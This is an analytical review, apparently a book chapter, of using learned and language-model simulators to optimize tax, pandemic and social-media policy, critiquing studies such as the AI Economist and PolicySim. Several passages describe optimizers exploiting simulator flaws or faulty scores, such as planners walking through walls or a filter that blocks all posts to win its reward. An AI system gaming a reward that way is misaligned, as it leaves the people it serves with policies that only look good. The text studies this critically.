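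Bhamidipaty and colleagues repaired the models by showing a judge two simulated runs and asking which was more realistic. They didn't ask which did better at the task because a judge might then prefer a run that cut through the wall. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy in the ten-by-ten maze rose to 93 per cent when they picked the starting points at random and to 97 per cent when they concentrated on moves the model was unsure about. The judge was a program that knew the true rules, and they measured the model's accuracy without checking whether planners stopped going through walls. The method also depends on judges who can recognize an impossible event. People know that walls are solid, but they have no comparable intuition about how many families a rent subsidy will attract.

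Two other experiments show how much the planning horizon matters. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that used a learned model on four simulated control tasks. The planner did best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were between 9 and 86 per cent worse than at its usual 6. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the scores that a learned model predicted on one task were close to those the policy achieved, so there was little sign that the model's errors were being exploited. The researchers thought this was probably because the horizon was short and the planner replanned from the actual state after every step.

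Governments can copy some of this by reviewing a policy every year and correcting the simulator's starting point. That helps with a bus timetable or a tax rate, but much less with a demolished neighbourhood, which they cannot restore at the next review.

A better prediction score does not guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (August 2026) compared three trained versions of a learned simulator on a task called TwoRoom. The usual test, accuracy one step ahead on data not used in training, would have selected the version that was worst at reaching distant goals. This may be because a more accurate model gives the optimizer clearer differences between actions, which lead it to choose extreme ones. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

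### When people respond to the policy, the score or the forecast

People may change their habits when a city changes its policy. This is the basis of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Suppose that 300 landlords a year repair their buildings before they decay, and that a simulator treats this number as fixed. If the city considers paying for repairs to 100 decayed buildings a year, the simulator predicts 400 repairs. But if 200 of the landlords let their buildings decay and wait for a grant, the city gets 100 early repairs and 100 paid ones, for a total of 200 instead of the original 300. An optimizer will favour such a scheme because the simulated landlords never change their habits and so cannot abuse it.

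A measure can become unreliable once it is a target. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, arises even when the simulator is right. Suppose a city wants more bus passengers and scores plans by the share of homes within 400 metres of a stop, because homes near stops have produced more passengers in the past. An optimizer could put a stop on every corner. The simulator would correctly predict a perfect score, but the buses would become so slow that people stopped riding them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of simulator exploitation can be restated as a faulty score in a correct simulator. Some faulty scores cannot be restated as simulator exploitation, so a better simulator cannot fix every bad target.

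Performative prediction occurs when a forecast changes the outcome it describes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, an American property website whose estimates of house prices affect what buyers pay. If a district's prices rise by 1 per cent plus half the rise the website forecasts, a forecast of 6 per cent produces a rise of 4 per cent, and a forecast of 2 per cent is exactly right.

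Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate forecasts are always possible even when forecasts influence the events they predict, but showed that they are often undesirable. For example, if builders invest wherever a city forecasts growth and leave wherever it forecasts decline, either forecast will come true. Either would pass a test of accuracy, though residents would clearly prefer one to the other. Validation against later data therefore becomes less informative once officials and investors start to act on a simulator's forecasts.

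### Ensembles, pessimism and randomized parameters

Engineers have developed several defences against simulator exploitation, mostly for robots and games. One is to use an ensemble, a set of models that fit the same data in different ways. The models tend to agree about familiar policies and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a warning.

In the original model of the two-suburb town, a suburb's score is 1 divided by its travel time. In a second model, the score halves with every extra 10 minutes of travel. Both models put 1,111 of the 3,333 residents in the far suburb when the trip there takes 20 minutes and the trip to the near suburb takes 10. The council wants the far suburb to grow, and the optimizer can choose a road of any speed.

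| Trip to far suburb | Original model | Second model | Average minus the gap | Average minus twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,333 | 1,381 | 1,310 | 1,262 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| 5 minutes | 2,222 | 1,953 | 1,818 | 1,548 |
| 1 minute | 3,030 | 2,170 | 1,740 | 880 |

The one-minute road scores highest under each model and under their average. The last two columns apply pessimism, a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. The optimizer chooses the 5-minute road if it subtracts the gap between the forecasts once, and the 10-minute road, which matches the shortest trip anyone in the town has made, if it subtracts the gap twice.

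The town's data cannot determine how large the penalty should be. Pessimism also steers the optimizer towards policies like those already tried. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this limits the ability to generalize that made learned models attractive.

The models can also agree and be wrong. Both forecast 1,667 people in the far suburb when the trip takes 10 minutes, because both assume that equally distant suburbs are equally attractive. The rival model that ignores travel time also fits the present town, and it forecasts 1,111 whatever the city builds. An ensemble without that rival would show no disagreement about the 10-minute road, even if the road would not cause anyone to move. The agreement among the urban models that Webster and Paulley compared had the same weakness.

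Another defence is to vary the simulator's parameters during training, which is called domain randomization. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) found that an optimizer will exploit a slightly faulty simulator, sometimes with behaviour that could damage a robot. They trained control policies for two machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and another that balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulator drew masses, friction and similar quantities at random, so a trick that worked at only one value of friction scored poorly overall. They stopped training once a policy's estimated shortfall on newly drawn parameters was small. The policies then worked on the real machines without further training.

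The method assumes that the real system resembles one of the simulated ones. Muratore and colleagues define their measure of transfer for a target drawn from the same distribution as the training simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the loss stays small compared with the length of the task if the set of possible simulators is finite or varies smoothly. Friction probably meets these conditions, since engineers know it exists and roughly how large it can be.

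Cities are harder because their simulators often leave out a whole process, and randomizing the parameters does not add it. Miller's search on World3 had the same limit, as do the AI Economist team's robustness tests on their pandemic simulator. The parameter ranges are also hard to set. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the true value, and if they are too wide, the optimizer may choose a cautious policy that doesn't work well anywhere.

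*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes how robot engineers can choose the ranges within which a simulator's parameters vary during training. The method trains a policy in simulation, tries it on the real machine, and uses the result to adjust the ranges for the next round. A laboratory can do this many times because a failed attempt to balance a pole does little harm. A city would have to adopt each policy, wait years for the outcome, and then work out how much of it the policy had caused.

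## The AI Economist's tax and pandemic policies

The AI Economist trains simulated workers and a tax-setting planner together. Salesforce Research, part of an American business-software company, published the first version in 2020 and a revised one in 2021. The group also applied the method to American pandemic policy in 2021.

### How the simulated workers earn and pay tax

The simulated workers live on a grid where wood and stone keep reappearing. A worker who uses one unit of each to build a house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as moving one square. A game lasts 1,000 time steps, divided into ten tax years. After training, the less skilled workers gathered and sold wood and stone, and the most skilled one bought them to build houses, although Zheng and colleagues had not assigned occupations.

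The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's inputs include what workers own and trade but not how skilled they are. One of its two scores multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one worker has everything. With two workers, equality is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between their holdings to their total. If they have 80 and 20 coins, equality is 0.4 and the score is 40. A tax that leaves them with 60 and 30 coins raises equality to 0.67 and the score to 60, although total output has fallen by a tenth. This score doesn't count effort, so a tax schedule that made everyone work twice as long for the same coins would get the same score. The other score averages the workers' own rewards, which fall with effort, and gives more weight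 to poorer workers.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable. A worker who faces a very high tax early in training may learn to do nothing, because work then takes effort and earns almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then under many random tax schedules, gradually raising the maximum rate. The planner started to improve its own schedule only after that.

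### The comparison with the Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with a world without taxes, a version of the 2018 American federal schedule, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For each level of income, the formula gives the marginal rate, which is the tax on the next coin earned:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society puts on an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The term a is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the tax rate is 26 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 9 per cent with an elasticity of 3.

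In the simulated economy, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity e was 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers set e to about 3. They attribute much of the difference to trade, which the formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rises, the skilled builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though they do not pay that tax. The researchers gave the formula the elasticity that worked best, an advantage it would not have in practice because a real treasury could not try every value.

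They first tested the method in a simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, where 100 workers each decided once how much to work. The planner learned almost the same tax schedule as Saez's formula gives and achieved about the same welfare. This is good evidence that the search works, because the planner reached a known answer without any economic theory. It doesn't show that the larger simulated world, where the planner beat the formula, resembles a real economy.

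| Workers | Gain in reward weighted towards the poor | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | over 2% | 8.6% |

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues reported a 16 per cent gain in equality times productivity with four workers. Their baseline then used the statistical estimate of elasticity, so the later, stronger baseline may explain part of the drop to 12 per cent, though they also changed the simulated world. The planner's advantage may be smaller with ten workers because the interactions that the formula ignores are weaker. With four workers, those interactions are especially strong because one builder can account for most of the demand for wood. Two sizes of economy are too few to tell whether the advantage would persist with millions of workers.

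In the main four-worker world, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side. The researchers wrote that they could not give an intuitive explanation for such schedules. In another set of worlds, water divided the map and only one side had wood. The planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled workers lived on the side with wood, and more when they lived on the other side. Zheng and colleagues count this as adaptability. It also means a finance ministry would have to know which of these worlds its country resembled before using any of the schedules.

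The simulated high earners learned, without instruction, to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent on anything more. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The planner still outscored the baselines. Proponents can fairly say that a planner trained against people who adapt is better prepared than one that assumes fixed behaviour, the assumption that the Lucas critique objects to. But the workers could avoid tax only in ways the simulation allowed. They could move work between years, but they could not hide income, emigrate or turn wages into dividends.

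### A trial with paid players

In 2020 the researchers also tested a tax schedule on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under each of the four tax systems in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus based on how well they did.

The researchers simplified the game for human players. They removed trade because no interface they tried was easy enough to use, and they divided the income cutoffs for the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the trained agents. They also replaced the adaptive planner with one fixed tax schedule, chosen from those that had matched or beaten the baselines in simulation. In the first batch of games, this schedule roughly tied with the Saez formula on equality times productivity. In the second, it beat every baseline on welfare weighted towards the poor.

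This is the most informative test of the tax work, because real people faced the schedule with money at stake. They also behaved differently from the simulated agents, for example by blocking each other's way to the wood and stone. But the trial left out trade, the interaction that the formula had handled worst, so the tie is hard to interpret. The researchers also discarded 14 of the 125 games because total output was very low, which they attributed to problems such as lost connections. If a tax schedule made some players give up, this rule would have removed the evidence. The trial also took place in the simulated world, so it tested how well the agents represented people but not how well that world represented the economy.

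### A pandemic simulator fitted to American data

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues replaced the invented economy with one fitted to American records of COVID-19. In this simulation, 51 actors represent the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each sets its restrictions on a ten-level scale of strictness and can change the level at most once every 28 days. Another actor, representing the federal government, decides every 90 days how much to pay each resident, up to $55 a day.

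The epidemic follows a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections each day equal a transmission rate multiplied by the number of susceptible people and by the infected share of the population. Suppose a state of a million people has 900,000 susceptible and 10,000 infected. An infection lasts 14 days on average, so about 714 people recover or die each day. At a transmission rate of 0.1, there are 900 new infections a day and the epidemic grows. If restrictions cut the rate to 0.07, there are 630 new infections a day and the epidemic shrinks. The simulator makes the rate a linear function of the state's restrictions 29 days earlier, and it predicts unemployment from past changes in the restrictions.

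Each government's score combines a health index, based on deaths, with an economic index, based on output. For each government, the researchers chose the weight on health that best explained its actual choices, assuming that it had got the balance it wanted. This avoids judging past governments by the researchers' own priorities.

After the experience with the tax schedules, Trott and colleagues used log-linear rules because they wanted people to be able to read them. For each level of strictness, the rule multiplies the state's current figures by learned weights, adds the results, and converts the totals into probabilities. With two levels and equal totals, each has a probability of 50 per cent. If a rise in infections adds 1 to the stricter level's total, its probability becomes 73 per cent. The learned weights make stricter policy more likely when more people are infected or susceptible,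 and looser policy more likely when more have recovered or been vaccinated. They also make looser policy more likely as time passes, regardless of the other figures. Trott and colleagues noted that a policymaker might want to remove this dependence on time, which would have been harder to spot in a large neural network.

In the simulator, the learned rules raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent over the policies governments actually followed, and 33 of the 51 states were better off. The rules started stricter and relaxed sooner, and they led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. They cut federal payments from $630 billion to $35 billion.

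The cut in payments came largely from an assumption. In the simulator, a dollar of federal payments adds a dollar to a state's output and costs the federal government at least a dollar, so at the federal level payments never improve the economic index. They help only by making states more willing to impose restrictions. The simulated payments cannot help a sick worker stay at home or keep a shop in business by supporting its customers. When the researchers gave health four times as much weight relative to the economy in the federal objective, average payments rose to $4.4 trillion. Proponents rightly value this openness about objectives, because it lets a government see how much the answer depends on its stated priorities. But both payment figures rest on the same assumptions about what payments do.

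### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data up to November 2020 and used December to tune it. They then compared its forecasts with data for January to April 2021, which is proper validation and more than most urban models of the 1960s received. The simulator accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths, after adjusting for population. These figures measure how well it forecast outcomes under the policies states had chosen, whereas the 4.7 per cent gain is a difference between those policies and others that no state tried.

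The comparison also gave the learned rules an advantage. They took effect in March 2020 but came from a simulator fitted to data from the rest of that year, which no governor had at the time. The researchers argue that the later data stand in for the expert knowledge a government would have.

To see what would happen if the calibration was wrong, the researchers varied the effect of restrictions on transmission by up to 15 per cent in either direction and the effect on unemployment by up to 50 per cent. The learned rules still outperformed past policy in most combinations, and lost their advantage only when both effects were far from their calibrated values. Part of this robustness is real, because a rule that responds to current infections, unlike a fixed plan, can tighten restrictions again if the first ones work less well than expected.

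The range for transmission was narrow, however. In 2020 many people probably stayed at home out of fear while states were imposing restrictions, but in the simulator the whole effect on transmission comes from the restrictions. If fear accounted for half of it, the true effect of restrictions would be 50 per cent below the calibrated value.

A wider range would still not have tested the simulator's structure. Trott and colleagues point out that a given level of restrictions always has the same effect in their model, although people may tire of obeying. For example, restrictions might cut transmission by 40 per cent the first time a state imposes them and by 20 per cent the second.

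| | First closure | Second closure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated simulator | 40% | 40% |
| Effect 15% weaker | 34% | 34% |
| Effect 15% stronger | 46% | 46% |
| Public that tires of closures | 40% | 20% |

Changing the parameter moves both closures together, so no value reproduces the last row. An optimizer choosing between one long closure and two short ones would therefore compare them wrongly at every setting tested.

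The simulator also leaves out infections that cross state lines, so a state that reopens early does no harm to its neighbours. This is a version of Forrester's boundary problem, with 51 boundaries instead of one. In the simulator, everyone in a state faces the same risk of illness and job loss, recovered people never catch the disease again, and there is only one variant of the virus. The researchers list most of these assumptions and add that, without data on what would have happened under other policies, they cannot rule out that the link between restrictions and outcomes is a coincidence.

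They also measured the gain in the same simulator they had used to train the rules, without an independent second estimate to guard against the optimizer's curse. Trott and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and wrote that they "do not endorse using the AI policies" for actual policymaking.

### Language models as planners and taxpayers

Later researchers used language models to replace first the planner and then the workers. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to propose taxes or incentives, showed it the resulting score, and asked again. The people were still agents trained by reinforcement learning, but in three small games. In one, seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if they pick too many, and the planner taxes the harvest. In this game, the language model needed about 36,000 simulated steps to settle on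 a policy, compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist's planner, and reached a similar score.

When Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes about the workers with a row of ones, the planner performed just as well in the original tax game. A fixed tax schedule, which a legislature can read and debate, therefore seems to have been enough in that game. On two of the three new games, the planner also did no better than a much simpler method that mostly repeats the best option found so far and occasionally tries another.

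Gasztowtt and colleagues observed that the language model tended to avoid extreme values. In a game about cleaning a polluted river, the best policy was a large payment for cleaning, and in some runs the model did not raise the payment far enough. Avoiding extremes might protect a government from something like the one-minute road, but it does not distinguish mistaken extremes from good ones. The researchers did not test any result outside the games, and they considered real use to be years away.

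Two systems from 2025 also use language models to simulate taxpayers. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. One language model decided how much each household worked and spent, and another set the tax rates. For the first 40 months, the tax-setting model had no clear lead in equality times productivity over the Saez formula or the US federal tax schedule, but it was consistently ahead of both from about month 80.

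In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity and more than 10 per cent unemployment, whereas in the AI Economist's simulator it always had the highest productivity. The two projects measure productivity somewhat differently, but their results conflict on whether redistribution lowers or raises output, which is the main question a tax planner has to answer. Wang and colleagues regard their result as the more realistic one, but they did not test it against a real tax change, so an optimizer would base its policy on whichever result its simulator produced.

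*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 100 simulated workers a written persona and skills drawn from American census data. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A small language model decides how many hours each worker works and, in one version, whether the worker is satisfied with the tax system. Dissatisfied workers receive a penalty, which the researchers set so that a tax schedule one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes would halve that worker's utility.

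Saez-type schedules did better than the language-model planner in the paper's simulations, although its abstract reports an improvement on Saez solutions. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93 per cent over the American federal schedule, and the Saez-type schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez-type schedule was not an independent benchmark, because Karten and colleagues found it by adjusting the planner's schedule. It is hard to believe that changing tax brackets would nearly double welfare in a real country. The satisfaction penalty may explain much of the gain, since a planner can raise welfare a great deal by matching opinions that the researchers wrote into the personas. The census data make the spread of skills realistic, but they contain no information about how these workers would respond to a new tax.

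Two papers from late 2026 place a language model inside a macroeconomic simulator. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model proposes several tax or pension policies, tests each in a learned simulator and picks one. This led to higher simulated GDP than having the same kind of model choose directly. In the tax task, the model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and the simulated people worked longer hours. GDP includes the output from those extra hours but not the lost free time, so the choice of taxes follows from the goal of raising GDP as much as from the economics.

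Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, trained a language model in six simulators of a type that central banks commonly use, in which equations describe how households and firms respond to policy and to each other. They wanted to judge the model's choices by their simulated consequences instead of by how sensible they sounded. They also moved a trained model from one simulator to another, which can expose a policy that relies on the quirks of the simulator it was trained in. However, all six simulators belong to the same family of economic models and may share mistakes.

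## Policies optimized on simulated people

The simulated taxpayers in these economies could do little besides work, trade and pay tax. Users of a social media platform mostly read and write short texts, which language models can also do, so platforms are an obvious place to try out policies on language-model agents. Platforms also change policy constantly, and a new rule about which posts people see, or how widely a post spreads, can affect millions of users within hours.

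Companies usually check such changes with A/B tests, which compare users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *PolicySim* that these tests detect harm only after it has reached real users. They built a simulated social network where an optimizer can try policies first.

### How PolicySim works

Huang and colleagues used one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to simulate 924 politically interested Twitter users from a dataset collected in 2020. A language model first inferred each user's likely identity, interests, posting style and habits from their past posts. The prompt includes this profile, so the same model acts differently for each user. In each round, a simulated user receives posts and news, draws on a memory of earlier rounds, and chooses one or more actions, such as replying, retweeting, following someone or doing nothing.

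Huang and colleagues trained the model on the platform data in two stages. They first adjusted it to reproduce what each user had done and written about an event. They then paired each real response with dissimilar ones that the untrained model had produced, and adjusted the model to make the real response more probable.

In every round, a language model also classifies each user's stance on an issue as −1 (against), 0 or 1 (in favour). The program then sets the user's running score to 80 per cent of the old score plus 20 per cent of the new classification, so a user at −1 whose latest posts are in favour moves to −0.6.

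PolicySim's optimizer is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the reward each pick brings. An option is either a post to recommend to a particular user or the probability that a particular user's posts will pass the platform's filter. Each round has four steps.

1. One neural network predicts the reward of each option.
2. A second network estimates how far the first has underrated it.
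3. The program adds the two numbers and carries out the options with the highest totals.
4. The simulated users react, and both networks learn from the rewards.

Suppose the first network predicts rewards of 0.30 and 0.20 for two options, and the second estimates that the first prediction is accurate and the other is 0.15 too low. The program picks the second option, with a total of 0.35. This bonus for underexplored options makes sense on a live platform, where trying an option reveals how people respond, but trying one in a simulator reveals only how the simulated users respond. The bonus can therefore lead the search towards options unlike anything in the platform data, which a pessimistic optimizer would avoid.

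### What the optimized policies did

Huang and colleagues gave the optimizer two separate goals. The first was to increase interaction between users with opposing views, without increasing hostility, in discussions of anti-abortion legislation in the weeks after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022. The second was to limit the spread of a slogan, classed as misinformation, that a fifth of the simulated users started posting. They compared PolicySim with two simpler bandit algorithms.

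| Policy | Average stance (spread) | Hostility score | Interactions across opposing views | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimized policy | 0.014 (0.47) | 0.056 | 4% | 40% |
| Mostly repeat the best option so far | 0.184 (0.42) | 0.043 | 14% | 26% |
| Give a bonus to little-tried options | 0.026 (0.34) | 0.063 | 50% | 30% |
| PolicySim | 0.376 (0.48) | 0.039 | 56% | 24% |

PolicySim cut the share of misinformed users from 40 to 24 per cent. If these figures include the fifth of users who started the slogan, the spread to everyone else fell from 20 percentage points to 4. But the simplest method reached 26 per cent, and the researchers do not report how much results varied between runs, so the difference may be chance. The reward also counted only how many users were misinformed, so the optimizer was not penalized for hiding harmless posts. A filter that blocked everyone's posts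 would have stopped the slogan and scored very well.

The reward for the first goal is half the gap between the two users' stances, multiplied by a weight for the type of reaction and reduced for hostility. A polite reply between users at 1 and −1 gets twice the reward of the same reply between users at 0.5 and −0.5, so the optimizer can increase the reward by keeping people far apart. Huang and colleagues cite a reduced spread of stances as a sign of greater diversity, but a smaller spread would mean less diversity, and in their results the spread rose from 0.47 to 0.48.

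The average stance changed much more. The optimized recommender moved the average simulated user from almost exactly neutral to 0.376, where positive numbers mean support for anti-abortion legislation. This shift was not part of the reward. If real users responded the same way, a platform that wanted more conversation across political lines would shift opinion on abortion as a side effect.

### What the tests of PolicySim measured

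Huang and colleagues compared the simulated posts with real ones. On one measure of similarity, the trained model scored 88, the untrained model 86 and a random baseline 74, so a high score is easy to get. The trained model chose the same action as the real user 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the untrained model and 36.1 per cent for the random baseline. This 5-point gain is weak evidence that the training worked, because each training stage alone lowered accuracy to about 54 per cent and the standard deviations were around 20 to 27 points.

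Even a reliable gain in accuracy would be weak evidence for the model's recommendations, because predicting what users did under Twitter's old feed differs from predicting how a new feed would change what they do. Suppose 65 per cent of a user's actions are retweets. A model that always predicts a retweet is right 65 per cent of the time, but it also predicts that no change to the feed will have any effect. The two-suburb model that ignored travel time had the same fault.

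Huang and colleagues fed the simulated users a series of headlines about abortion and tracked the average stance across the network. It fell quickly and then slowly rose, "mirroring the expected public opinion trajectory", which they took as evidence that the simulation was realistic. They did not compare the curve with polls. They had chosen each headline to shift opinion, and the language model came out in 2024, so its training text may have included people's reactions to the ruling.

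The starting network had only 302 links among its 924 users. Those links could connect at most 604 people, so at least 320 users had none. Huang and colleagues justify using language models partly with a proof that rule-based agents who keep averaging their neighbours' opinions end up agreeing exactly. The proof requires a chain of links between every pair of users. That takes at least 923 links among 924 users, so the proof does not apply to their starting network.

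PolicySim never tested an optimized policy on people, whereas The AI Economist tested one tax schedule on paid players. PolicySim scored its policies in the same simulator that trained them, which does not guard against the optimizer's curse. The sim-to-real gap could be small or large, and it can't be estimated from the text scores or the opinion curve.

### Simulated readers and real news

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared another simulated platform with a human experiment in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They generated 15,000 agents, each with an age, gender and education, and ran them all on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They dropped those that never acted, leaving 13,835. In each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. To study how a platform could get people to engage with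 verified news, they randomly assigned the agents to five kinds of feed.

| Feed | News actions per step | News as share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| 2 posts replaced with news | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| 4 posts replaced with news | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| 2 news posts, shown as if from celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| 2 news posts, moved to first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

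Earlier studies, such as one by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg in 2025, tested whether a simulated platform reproduced known social patterns. Li and colleagues instead tested whether theirs reproduced the effect of an intervention, which is closer to what a platform needs to know. Their benchmark was a field experiment in which researchers nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. People in the experiment watched videos, whereas the simulated agents liked, commented, reposted or followed, so the team compared each group's response per extra percentage point of news shown.

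In the YouTube experiment, news rose by 12.0 points as a share of recommendations and by 16.3 points as a share of viewing, or 1.36 points of viewing for each extra point of recommendations. For the agents, the ratio was 1.33 with two added news posts and 1.11 with four. An agent that picked posts without reading them would have a ratio of 1, because its actions would follow the contents of the feed, so the ratios should be compared by how far they exceed 1. By that measure, the agents with four added posts showed less than a third of the extra interest in news that people showed.

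The match also depends on a recalculation. The YouTube researchers had reported that news rose by 8.7 points as a share of recommendations, which would make the human ratio 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the rise from the raw data so that it covered the same users and days as the viewing figure. That choice is defensible, but without it the simulation would not look accurate.

Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, but Li and colleagues had no human experiment to compare it with. In the unchanged feed, the first three posts received 70 per cent of all actions. Agents engaged with 85 per cent of the posts in first place and 0.7 per cent of those in eleventh place or lower. News in first place did no better than other posts there, so moving an advertisement to the top would probably have had as large an effect.

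People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so the direction of the effect is probably right. But people scroll, while a language model receives all 40 posts as a single text and may give too much weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the effect. An optimizer searching these five feeds for the most engagement would choose the one whose score depends most on how language models process text.

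### How well language models predict the results of experiments

According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter a great deal when an optimizer gives different users different feeds, because it must predict who will respond to what. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that simulated participants recovered the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size.

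In the best-known test, published in *Nature* in 2026, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments involving almost 120,000 people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked messages well but estimated their effects at about twice the real size. Averaging its forecasts with people's gave better results than either alone.

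Ranking is valuable in itself. Across 156 comparisons from these experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones. If that held for ten messages whose effects follow a bell curve, GPT-4's top-ranked message would on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a message picked at random, while the best message would be 1.54 better. The correlation may be lower for a campaign choosing between messages on one topic, because some of it comes from differences between experiments on different topics.

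In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed these data and found that a common accuracy test is very easy to pass. A simulation passes if its effect is close enough to the human effect, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Suppose the margin is 0.20 standard deviations and the human effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. A simulation that always predicts no effect will pass, because the upper confidence limit on the difference is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.13, which is below 0.20.

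GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and predicting zero every time would have passed on 72. Predicting zero also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are real evidence, since a simulation that did not respond to the messages would have been expected to produce fewer than two such passes. Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-4's average squared error was only 10 per cent lower than that of predicting zero, partly because a forecast of exactly twice the true effect misses by as much as a forecast of zero. After they rescaled GPT-4's forecasts for each study using the other studies, the error was 66 per cent lower.

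Such a correction needs similar past experiments on people, and it may not carry over to another model. Shao and colleagues also had a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, play the participants in two experiments about climate change. In one, researchers had told Americans that 79 per cent of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. This shifted the real participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.35 standard deviations, but the simulated participants' beliefs by 0.07. Halving the forecasts would have reduced GPT-4's error but increased this one.

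The most encouraging results come from asking models to predict a policy's effects directly, without simulating people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked them to forecast the effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy. On 862 forecasts from 21 papers, the average squared error of GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, was 47 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. The models' uncertainty ranges were about as wide as they should have been. Their forecasts were only slightly too large, with a predicted effect of 0.10 corresponding to a real one of about 0.09.

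This is strong evidence that language models know a good deal about which interventions work, but it does not show that simulating a crowd of people improves on asking a model for a forecast directly. Economists also chose every intervention in the sample, presumably because they thought it worth a trial, whereas an optimizer can propose policies that no economist would test.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

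Developers often judge simulated people by whether their answers look like human answers, as Huang and colleagues did. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations with realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They had three small language models play 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging climate action.

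The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two simple statistical models fitted to human data were off by 23 to 24 points. But for the intervention effects, the language models were off by about 9 points and the statistical models by about 4. Across countries, the correlation between realism and accuracy about effects was only 0.10.

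Without data on the effects, a careful developer would choose the prompt that gives the most realistic answers for the control group, who received no intervention. Li and Ji then tested this approach. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers included examples of answers from similar people, but it made the estimated effects worse in 8 of 9 cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on people's actual behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason through a psychological theory, improved the estimated effects in 8 of 9 cases, but comparing realism did not reliably identify it. The usual way of choosing a prompt can therefore make the estimated effects much less accurate.

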